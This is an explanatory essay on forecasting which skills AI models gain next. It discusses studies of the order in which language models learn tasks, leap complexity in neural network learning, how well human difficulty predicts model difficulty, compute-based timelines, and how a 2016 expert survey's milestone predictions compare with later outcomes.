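The models first learned to copy a string and to work out whom a simple pronoun refers to. Next they learned to capitalize letters, then to form plurals and "-ing" words, then to do tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. They learned multi-step arithmetic and many of the composite tasks last or not at all.

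The rank correlation between two models is 1 if they learn the tasks in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Across the 45 possible pairs of the ten models, it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The lowest correlation was between a model with 410 million parameters and a model from another family with 13 billion. Amber and Crystal, which have 7 billion parameters each, had a correlation of 0.87, although Amber trained mainly on ordinary language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code. If a skill's frequency in the training text determines when a model learns it, as in the quantization model, such different texts might have produced less similar orders.

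The results for components and composites were less consistent. Liu and colleagues count 76 cases, without explaining how they get that number from 38 composites. In 54 cases (71 percent), the composite emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it emerged before one component, and in 3 it emerged before both.

The 71 percent may overstate how often models learned the components first, because the composite only has to come "no earlier" than the component. If both first pass 80 percent in the same saved copy, the case counts as in order, even if the model learned the composite first. The paper gives the distance between copies as roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 copies spread over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. A composite that no copy passes also counts as no earlier. Twelve of the 38 composites end with writing a word backwards, and scores on such tasks usually stayed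 at zero throughout training.

### Why the order needs a fixed threshold

The models agreed on the order only when a skill had to reach the same score in every model. Liu and colleagues compared four rules, using 36 pairs of models:

| A skill counts as present when its score | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Passes 80% and stays there for three copies | 0.79 | 0.60 |
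| Reaches 50% of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Reaches 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

A threshold set relative to each model's best score can give a weak model credit for a skill that it never learns. Suppose a strong model scores 5, 20, 45 and 90 percent on a task in four successive copies, while a weak one scores 5, 6, 8 and 9 percent. If a model counts as having learned the task when it reaches half of its best score, the strong model learns it in the third copy and the weak one in the first. Half of the weak model's best score is 4.5 percent, so it gets credit for learning the task earlier even though it fails about nine questions out of ten. With a fixed threshold of 50 percent, the strong model learns the task in the fourth copy and the weak one never does.

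The researchers think a model crosses a fixed threshold on a task when its method for that task starts to work, and that models share the order in which this happens. But tasks that a model never learns all tie for last place in its order, so two models' orders may agree partly because the same tasks are too hard for both. When a model crosses a fixed threshold also depends on how fast it learns, as well as when it starts learning. This may not matter for forecasting, since policymakers usually want to know when a model will reach a given standard, not when it will start improving.

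### When a composite comes first

If a composite task requires a component skill, and both tests use the same questions, every success on the composite task includes a success on the component. The composite score therefore can't be higher unless errors cancel out. When it is higher, the cause must be a difference between the tests, luck, or a way to solve the task without the component skill.

Differences between the tests probably explain the three cases in which a composite came before both components. All three involve giving the first letter. When Liu and colleagues tested this skill alone, the model had to find the first letter of a sentence such as "the cat went up the tree". In the composites, it had to find the first letter of a single word, which may be easier. For capitals, the separate test may be the easier one, because the model only has to turn "b" into "B", while in the composites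 it has to write whole words in capitals. A model may well pass the separate test early even if it learns to capitalize whole words late.

Luck matters most on short tests. The test of capitals has only 26 questions, so a model with a true success rate of 75 percent will pass the 80 percent threshold about one time in three. On a composite with 178 questions, the chance is about 6 percent. The researchers record the first copy that passes, so every additional copy is another chance to pass by luck. Here, luck would tend to make the component look early and hide an inversion. But a bad draw could also delay a component whose true rate is well above the threshold, creating an inversion. Requiring three passes in a row reduces the problem, but the paper doesn't report a new count of inversions under that rule.

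Widely spaced copies can't create an inversion by themselves, because if the component passes first, the researchers will record it in the same copy as the composite or in an earlier one. Wide spacing can hide an inversion by turning it into a tie, or make a small delay caused by noise look like a lag of tens of billions of tokens.

A model can also solve a composite task without using the component skill. For example, one task asks for the first letter of the Spanish translation of an English word. For "hello" the answer is "h", because the Spanish is "hola", but a model that skips the translation and gives the first letter of "hello" also gets it right. More generally, Khandelwal and Pavlick, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that models compute some compositions step by step and others directly.

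A model may also learn only the part of a component that its task requires. In the single-author preprint *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained very small networks on a task that depends on one of five sums. A simple classifier could then read that sum from the network's internal state 97 to 98 percent of the time, but the other four only 5 to 10 percent of the time. On a test of all five sums, such a network would seem to have skipped a step, even though it had learned the sum its task required.

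The 22 inversions are therefore weak evidence that models can skip steps they need, and better evidence that a researcher's list of steps can differ from the steps a model uses.

### Predicting a learning curve from similar tasks

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how a model's score on a composite task had changed during training, without using any of its scores on that task. They did this in three stages:

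1. For each task, they took prompts that the model answered correctly and recorded the network's internal activity just before the answer. The average is the task's function vector.
2. They measured how close the vectors of different tasks were to one another.
3. They predicted the hidden score at each point in training from the scores on the other tasks at that point, using the similarities to set the weights.

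The prediction has the form

predicted score(t) = w₁ · a₁(t) + w₂ · a₂(t) + …

Here a₁(t), a₂(t), and so on are the scores on the other tasks at time t. The weights depend only on the function vectors, so they stay the same throughout training.

The researchers made these predictions for 26 composites in nine models. In this study, R² measures whether the predicted and actual curves rise and fall together, even if one is much higher than the other. It averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and the average error was 7 to 20 points out of 100. When the researchers predicted from simple tasks only, the error rose in all nine models, by 13.5 points on average. But R² rose slightly in two models and fell only a little in most of the others. So the simple tasks still helped predict the shape of many curves, but they predicted their height poorly.

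Liu and colleagues attribute this to a "composition bottleneck", meaning that composite skills share a difficulty that their components lack. A model might form "-ing" words and write capitals well but have trouble doing one after the other. GPT-4's trouble with combining skills in Skill-Mix also suggests such a bottleneck.

There may also be a more mundane reason. Many of the composites have a near-duplicate, such as translating from French and capitalizing the result, and doing the same from Spanish. Removing the other composites removes the near-duplicate too. The formula also has no constant term, so a task that resembles none of the others gets a prediction close to zero. This would make the predicted height wrong but leave much of the shape intact.

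The main limitation for forecasting is in the first stage. A function vector requires correct answers, so the model must already do the task correctly at least some of the time. The method also uses scores on other tasks from the same moment. It can reconstruct how a model acquired a skill, but it can't predict when a model will acquire one it lacks.

### The order in which children learn

Children learn some kinds of sentences before others, and Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, asked whether language models do the same. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds, and tested each copy every 100 training steps. The 96 tests paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the model got a point if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would earn 50 percent.

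Evanson and her co-authors compared the models with children in an earlier study, which covered 54 Hebrew speakers between 18 months and almost 6 years old. The children first used simple sentences, then questions with words such as "what", then relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw sang". The researchers found one roughly matching test for each stage. In 46 of the 48 models, scores on the three tests passed 55 percent in the same order. If the order were random, about 8 models would have followed the children's order.

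However, the models learned many skills at once rather than finishing one stage before starting the next. Evanson and colleagues sorted the tests that models eventually passed into early, middle and late groups, and the models were already improving on 95 percent of these tests within the first 300 training steps. They improved more slowly on the late group. This helps forecasting because a hard skill that starts to improve early can leave a trend to extrapolate.

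Across the wider set of tests, the order in which the 48 models learned had an average correlation of 0.74. For this comparison, Evanson and colleagues used a relative threshold, counting a test as learned once a model reached 90 percent of its final score. This probably worked better here than in the implicit curriculum study because all the models had the same design and training text, so their final scores should have been similar. Oddly, though, a test of subject-verb agreement in a simple sentence was among the last that models learned, while one with a long-distance question was among the first. The researchers suspect that noise can push an early score over the threshold when the final score is low.

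The match with children is also weaker than 46 out of 48 suggests. The children had to use the sentences in their own speech, while the models only had to choose between two versions. The models could also pass by matching the verb to the nearest noun. This shortcut works for "The cat of the lady is hungry", where both nouns are singular, but fails for "The cats of the lady are hungry". When one noun was singular and the other plural, the 48 models never did better than chance on the relative-clause test, so they passed the final stage without learning the grammar it was meant to test. A larger GPT-2 trained on about 200 times as much text scored above 75 percent on such sentences, so in this case the shortcut came before the grammar.

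### Why a missing step can be costly

One reason why models might learn components first is that a composite is much harder to find without them. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied this with networks that have to learn a formula from examples. Each example has d inputs, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. The output depends on only a few of the inputs, and the network has to find out which. Two possible formulas are

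x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

and

x₁x₂x₃

In the sum, the output averages 1 when x₁ is +1 and −1 when x₁ is −1, so the network can find x₁ without the other inputs. The term x₁x₂ then makes x₂ easier to find, and x₁x₂x₃ does the same for x₃. The product alone lacks the first two terms, so the network has to find all three inputs at once. This product is the three-bit odd-or-even puzzle that Michaud and colleagues used, written with +1 and −1.

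Abbe and colleagues measure the difference with what they call leap complexity. Put the terms of a formula in some order and count how many new inputs each term introduces. The largest of these counts is the biggest jump in that order. The leap is the smallest value that the biggest jump can have in any order:

Leap = min over orders of max over terms (number of new inputs in the term)

The sum has a leap of 1, because each term adds one input. The product has a leap of 3. The researchers' general claim is that a network needs a number of training steps that grows like d^(k−1) for a formula with a leap of k, or like d when k is 1. The last column ignores constants and logarithmic factors:

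| Formula | Leap | Steps grow like | With 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | 50 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d | 50 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | 2,500 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ | 312,500,000 |

The second row shows that a single missing step may slow learning only a little. Without x₁x₂, the network has to find two inputs together, but the number of training steps still grows roughly in proportion to d. It rises steeply only when more steps are missing. Putting one back can help a lot. If the formula in the last row also contained x₁x₂x₃ as a separate term, its leap would fall from 6 to 3 and the last figure to 2,500.

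These figures show how fast training time grows, not how long training takes. In one experiment, a network with 50 inputs took up to 5,000 steps to find the three inputs in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. In another, the terms introduced one, four, four and five new inputs in turn. The error stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply each time the network found the next group of inputs.

For most networks the general claim is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it only for certain formulas, with inputs drawn from a bell curve instead of +1 and −1, and for networks with two layers. They also had to modify the training, for instance by training one layer after the other. Their theory assumes that the network sees new examples at every step. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) showed that when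 a network uses the same batch of examples just twice, it can begin to learn many formulas whose leap should have made them slow to learn. This disproved a conjecture in Abbe and colleagues' paper about how much reuse could help.

Some symmetrical formulas stay hard even then. The product x₁x₂x₃ appears to be one of them under the definition that Dandi and colleagues use, because reversing the signs of x₁ and x₂ together leaves it unchanged. The contrast between the sum and the product therefore seems to hold, but the leap does not always predict how hard something is to learn.

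For language models, the theory is only an analogy, since nobody can write translation or programming as a sum of terms with known inputs. It suggests that whether a model can skip a step depends partly on the training data. If the text contains many examples of the intermediate tasks, the model can learn the composite skill gradually. Without them, the model could still learn it with enough training, but that may take much longer. A developer who adds such examples might therefore produce a skill years earlier than a forecast based on earlier models' training text would suggest, or hardly any earlier if only one step was missing.

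### Hard for people, easy for models

Many of the most striking skips only seem like skips because skills are ranked by how hard people find them. In the spring of 2026, the best models could solve many of the research problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 but scored near zero on the games in ARC-AGI-3, which people can solve. A ranking by human difficulty would have placed the games before research mathematics.

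The same thing happens with everyday tasks. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on the kinds of task that economists use in experiments to make people work. The models averaged 100 percent on addition, which economists consider demanding, but had trouble with visual searches such as counting zeros, which people find less demanding. *CogToM* (2026), a benchmark about understanding what other people perceive and think, compared models' scores with how often two human experts agreed on the answer. The two were similar on most tasks, but on those about perception, the experts agreed every time and the models averaged under 30 percent. Experts may also agree on hard questions, but they considered these common sense.

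A model can even fail after someone makes a task easier. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed well-known puzzles so that the answers became trivial. The leading models of mid-2025 often failed these versions, although they could solve problems that needed the same logic but were described differently. They may have failed partly because they followed the familiar puzzle instead of the changed one. Newer models have replaced them, so this result is weak evidence of what models fail at now.

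How hard a task is for people still partly predicts whether a model can do it. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, solved 13 percent of the puzzles where all three judgments were wrong and 41 percent of those where all three were right. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles where all three were wrong, so human failure was no longer a good sign that a puzzle was too hard for a model that strong.

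Language models can become more like people as they grow in which sentences they find difficult. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven kinds of confusing sentence by how hard they were for people and for models. With one exception, the rankings became more alike as models grew. The main remaining difference was that models had particular trouble with garden-path sentences, which readers misinterpret at first.

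These results show that a ranking by human difficulty, including one by working time, will put some skills in the wrong order. The size of the error varies with the task, and a forecaster who looks only at an average correlation between people and models will miss the exceptions. The results don't show that models skip steps in their own learning. Counting zeros isn't a component of addition, so a model that can add but can't count zeros hasn't skipped a step it needed to learn addition.

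### Stages that fall between releases

Outsiders usually see only the models that companies release. Suppose a model in training improves steadily on a component and on a composite that uses it, and a skill counts as present at 80 percent. These invented scores follow two S-curves of the same shape, with the composite two months behind:

| Month | Component | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2% |
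| 2 | 27% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 12% |
| 4 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 88% | 50% |
| 6 | 95% | 73% |
| 7 | 98% | 88% |

The component skill passes the threshold in month 5 and the composite skill in month 7. If the company releases its models in months 1 and 7, the first fails both tests and the second passes both. The model seems to have skipped the stage at which it had only the component skill, but that stage lasted two months, and a release in month 5 would have shown it.

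Outsiders will miss the stage when a model has a component skill but not the composite if no release falls between the two. If the component arrives g months before the composite, and releases come R months apart, the chance that a release falls between them is g/R, as long as g is less than R. With a gap of two months and a release every six, outsiders would miss the intermediate stage two times out of three. Faster progress would shorten the gap, so they would miss it more often.

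Partial scores reduce the problem because they show more than whether a model passes. If someone had tested the month 4 model, its scores of 73 percent and 27 percent would have shown which skill was ahead. If researchers had tested only the smallest and largest models, they would also have missed the stage at which models name George Washington as both the first and the second president. A company can test its unreleased models, so it can often tell a real jump from a missing observation when outsiders can't.

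### How far the order reaches

In the best-supported order, models learn to copy first, then to make simple changes to letters and words, then to translate, and then to do arithmetic with several steps. They usually learn component skills no later than the composite skills built from them. If a model still fails at a component that a composite skill requires, that composite skill probably isn't next. Once the model has all the components, the composite skill could be next, but it may still be a long way off because combining skills can itself be hard.

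A correlation of 0.81 is only a rough guide to which skill comes next. If the times at which models learn tasks follow a bell curve, two models with this correlation will learn about one in five pairs of tasks in opposite orders. The order of copying and multistep arithmetic will rarely change, so most of the reversals must involve tasks that models learn at about the same time, which are the ones a forecaster has to tell apart.

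The evidence also comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues chose tasks that a model with a billion parameters could eventually learn, and followed only the training before reinforcement learning. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which may favor a different order because a company can choose which tasks to reward. Outsiders can't repeat the study on a model such as GPT-6 Astra, because they would need copies saved during its training. Models usually learn to translate a word before they learn to capitalize the translation, but whether they must learn to write a short program before they can repair a large one is still a guess.

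## Can extrapolation name skills that nobody is testing?

An order of learning, like a trend line, covers only the skills that someone has listed. In March 2025, Ege Erdil argued in an essay for Epoch AI that forecasters who start from what models can do now will miss most of what comes later. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that models already do a little. For tasks that they can't do at all, he recommends working out how much computation and data each task needs and how good the algorithm must be.

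### What a 2016 list left out

Erdil's main example is a table of what AI could do in 2016, taken from Ng's *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016), which Ng wrote for executives while he was head of AI at Baidu, a Chinese internet company. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the skills that stood out nine years later. Ng also gave a rule for what would come next. If a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably do it now or soon. This rule ranks tasks by how long they take a person, so it pointed to tasks such as spotting suspicious behavior on security video and not to programming, which takes much longer than a second.

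The table is weaker evidence than it seems, because other people had already named the missing skills. A few months earlier, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had surveyed machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asking when AI would write simple programs, answer factual questions, write school essays and do well in a mathematics competition. Anyone could list these skills by thinking about what people do, even though nobody could have found them by extrapolating from what AI could do in 2016.

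The Epoch AI essay also describes how economists repeatedly mistook the limits of one method for the limits of AI. In 2013, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could write rules for. After programs that learn from labeled examples took over, other economists described AI as a source of cheap predictions. Models then started to write and draw. Erdil's last piece of evidence is a graph of mathematics scores that jump when models use more computation to answer. The graph shows a sudden change in how fast models improved at a skill that people were already testing.

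Leaving skills off the list can distort a forecast, as Erdil's reconstruction of Acemoglu's economic forecast shows. In it, about 20 percent of tasks are exposed to language models, and it would be profitable to automate 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. A cost saving of 15 percent on those tasks raises output by about 0.8 percent, close to Acemoglu's 0.7. If new skills doubled the share of exposed tasks, the estimate would double too.

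### Reasoning from the human brain

For any task that people can do, the human brain proves that some network can do it. Erdil uses this to list what would be enough:

1. About 10^15 operations per second while the network runs.
2. About 10^24 operations of training, which is 10^15 a second for the billion seconds before a person turns 30.
3. A learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, since the genome has to hold it, that a search of fewer than 10^45 operations can find. That is a physical limit on how much evolution could have computed.
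4. As much training data as a person takes in while growing up.

He thinks that developers already have everything but the algorithm for most tasks. Since nobody knows how much computation it will take to find one, he gives each power of ten between the amount used so far and 10^45 the same probability. If developers have used 10^s operations and multiply that by 10^g before 2030, then

chance of finding it by 2030 = g / (45 − s)

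He puts s between 26 and 30 and g at 3, and gets about 20 percent. He then halves this in case the whole approach is wrong, which leaves a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He believes the true figure is considerably higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The estimate before halving depends on the assumptions as follows:

| Used so far | Growth by 2030 | Upper limit | Chance |
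|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 1,000 times | 10^45 | 20% |
| 10^26 | 1,000 times | 10^45 | 16% |
| 10^30 | 100 times | 10^45 | 13% |
| 10^30 | 10,000 times | 10^45 | 27% |
| 10^30 | 1,000 times | 10^35 | 60% |

A 10,000-fold error in the estimate of past computation hardly matters. The upper limit matters much more, and it is a bound on the computation evolution used, not an estimate of what engineers need. If 10^35 operations were certain to be enough, the chance would triple.

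This formula also can't predict which skill comes next. It uses one threshold for human-level ability, which implies that all the missing skills arrive together when somebody finds the algorithm.

An older forecast of this kind went wrong because of one number, the rate at which algorithms improve. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation human-level AI would need and how fast developers were approaching that amount, and arrived at a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she predicted spending and chip prices well. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, and later estimates put the gain at 200 percent. If developers' computation grows 3.6-fold a year, they would need 15 years to cover ten powers of ten under her assumption, and less than ten years under the later estimate.

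Cotra relied mainly on a study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Later research found that measured progress in algorithms can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. So a forecaster who reasons from difficulty still has to extrapolate, but from trends in spending, chips and algorithms instead of test scores.

### Which tasks the argument puts first

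Erdil (2024) gives a more specific version in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. The paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that computers do well at formal reasoning, which people find hard, and badly at seeing and moving, which people find easy. Erdil argues that the genome, at about 400 megabytes, is too small to specify the strengths of the brain's connections, which would fill about 100 million megabytes. Evolution must therefore have worked on the brain's design and its way of learning. The selection pressure to improve these lasted longest and was strongest for old skills that matter for survival, such as sight and movement.

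AI should then catch up first on recent skills for which there is plenty of data. Erdil names the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and large parts of senior management. He expects AI to take longer to learn the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. As a rough test, he suggests that AI will probably learn a task early if the best people are far better at it than the average person with the same training.

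So reasoning from difficulty can produce names, but only of whole occupations. By December 2024, models were already writing programs and stories and solving mathematics problems, so someone extrapolating from those abilities could have written much the same list. Management is the boldest prediction on the list, but Erdil expects AI to help managers more than replace them.

One result since then fits his account badly. Running is an old skill, and natural selection would have favored good runners. Yet Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that a robot finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, against a human record of about 57 minutes. The previous year's winning robot took 2 hours and 40 minutes. Long legs and liquid cooling helped, though, and running fast is little evidence that a robot could repair an engine.

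*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* rejects this way of ranking tasks, arguing that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample. AI researchers lose interest in tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, and in tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Among the tasks that remain, those that are hard for one will seem easy for the other. Object recognition was also a standard example of a hard task for AI until performance rose sharply around 2012, using ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s.

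These objections weaken the slogan more than they weaken Erdil's version, which takes data into account and doesn't treat difficulty for people as a simple guide. But he calls it speculative, and he doesn't check it against past tasks either.

The same critic thinks we can manage without such forecasts, because new technology spreads slowly enough for people to adapt. Waymo, for example, began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. The argument is a reasonable answer to worries about jobs, but it's less reassuring about a dangerous skill, since one person could misuse it long before most companies adopt it.

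### No law of new skills

Some skeptics worried in 2024 that forecasters would expect too much. Scaling laws describe loss, and users don't care about loss. Larger models had gained new skills up to then, but no law predicted that the next ones would. If models can do only the kinds of task that appear in their training text, they will eventually stop gaining new skills. Forecasters couldn't foresee this from a trend line. Processor clock speeds, for example, rose for decades and then leveled off in the 2000s.

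Models have kept gaining new skills, including the research mathematics in FrontierMath Tier 4. The skeptics' argument was wrong if read as a forecast of an early plateau. But it was about making models larger, and developers also changed how they trained them, so we can't tell how far size alone would have taken them.

### What researchers expected in 2016

Experts may be able to name the next skills even if no formula can. Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Before the survey, Grace and colleagues prepared 32 milestones after interviews with people in the field. At least 24 respondents considered each milestone, which counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to.

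In February 2023, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* judged which milestones AI had reached. For these eight, either that post or later news gives an outcome:

| Milestone | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | not by early 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | by early 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | not by early 2023 |
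| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | by early 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | by early 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | probably 2023, disputed |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | April 2026, over a longer distance |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | December 2025, disputed |

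The eight milestones make 28 pairs, and the order is now known for 18 of them. The researchers predicted 12 of those correctly. Three of the six errors involve Angry Birds, which the researchers rated the easiest task of all (Grace 2017). They also expected the Putnam result to come 22 years after the running robot, but it came four months before.

Several verdicts are debatable. The robot ran 21 kilometers, not 5, though at its average pace it would cover 5 in about 12 minutes, faster than any person has run that distance. The scoring post's verdict on another milestone, beating the best StarCraft 2 players, changed after publication.

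The essay milestone caused the most disagreement. One teacher gave two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or less, and another gave one a 5 out of 9. A philosophy professor called a paper the best in his class before the student admitted to using ChatGPT, but nobody knows how much of it the student wrote. The post's author decided that AI had not reached the milestone, but later thought that GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably had.

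The Putnam evidence comes from Axiom, the company that built the system. Its *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that its program AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 exam, 8 of them within the exam time. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* adds that the other four took a few more days. The proofs are public and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so readers don't have to take the company's word that they are correct. Eight full solutions earn 80 of 120 points, and the best students have scored higher in some years. But even if only the problems solved within the time limit count, the forecast of 2050 was far too late.

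The researchers accurately predicted how many of the 32 milestones would be met overall. The scoring post estimates that they expected about 9 by early 2023, and by its count 10 were met. Their Brier score for yes-or-no outcomes was 0.21 (lower is better). It would have been 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone to come 1.5 times as fast.

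The experts were much worse at predicting which milestones would come. Someone who gave all 32 the same 28 percent chance would also have expected nine to come, and would have scored 0.22. By this measure, the experts' forecasts for individual tasks added almost nothing to their forecast of the total. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the post rounded their probabilities down to the nearest one they had stated. Shuffling their dates among the milestones also gave a much worse score of 0.31. Still, text and code milestones came sooner than they expected, and games and robotics milestones came later.

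Their answers also depended on the wording. The typical respondent said ten years when asked how long it would take for AI to have a 50 percent chance of composing a Top 40 song, but 27.5 percent when asked for the chance of it happening within ten years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) describes a repeat of the survey in late 2019, in which researchers expected several of the near-term milestones sooner than the 2016 group had.

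The list has gaps too. It includes writing a sorting program, but not fixing a fault in a large program or breaking into a computer system. In 2016 it was possible to name many skills that AI lacked, but not to know which ones people would care about ten years later.

### Whether experts expect too little

Respondents to recent surveys predict benchmark scores, which are harder to dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, published in 2026, describes a survey from the end of 2025 in which respondents predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, so the forecast for 2030 came true almost five years early.

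A reader of the report pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems at the time of the question. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the leading models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve five or more of the 15 by luck about one time in twenty. So the experts probably expected too little, but we can't tell by how much.

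The Forecasting Research Institute had found the same bias before, in forecasts for MMLU, a mathematics test called MATH and a reading test called QuaLITY. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events, underestimated progress on these tests as well. But raising every expert forecast wouldn't reliably make them more accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts in another survey were about right on benchmarks for 2025 and too low on AI companies' revenue. One participant, who writes for Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks.

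### When the training method changes

Experts and trend lines can both fail when developers start to train models in a new way. Reasoning models are the clearest case. A model that learns only by predicting text learns from what people wrote down, and people usually publish the finished solution without the dead ends and corrections. Reinforcement learning instead rewards whatever steps led to a correct answer. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, so the model can learn to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. The p^L formula gives a rough estimate of how much this can matter. If a model that goes wrong on 1 percent of steps learns to fix nine out of ten of its errors, the task length at which it has an even chance of success rises from 69 steps to about 690. Its success rate on the first try at each step stays the same, and its loss on ordinary text may not change either.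 A forecaster who tracked only those two measures would not see that long tasks that had seemed years away were coming within reach, as may have happened with SWE-bench Verified.

Reinforcement learning has limits that make some skills better candidates than others. The model has to succeed sometimes, or there is nothing to reinforce. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

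1 − (1 − p)^n

A thousand attempts produce at least one success 63 percent of the time if the success rate is one in a thousand, but only 0.1 percent of the time if it is one in a million. The rare successes that Hu and colleagues found a way to count may therefore show which skills developers could soon train.

The other requirement is a reliable way to check results. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that the availability of such a check, rather than human evolution, may explain where AI reasoning does well. A program can play millions of games of chess and learn at once who won each one, but it has no equally quick way to find out whether a legal argument is good.

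Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks with measurable criteria for success. They were wrong that a programmer would have to write the rules, but Epoch AI notes that clear criteria now matter because they make reinforcement learning easier. A forecaster in 2026 could therefore list tasks that a program can check and that models occasionally get right. The list might include skills that no benchmark covers yet, but the forecaster would be assuming that the next training method will also need a checker.
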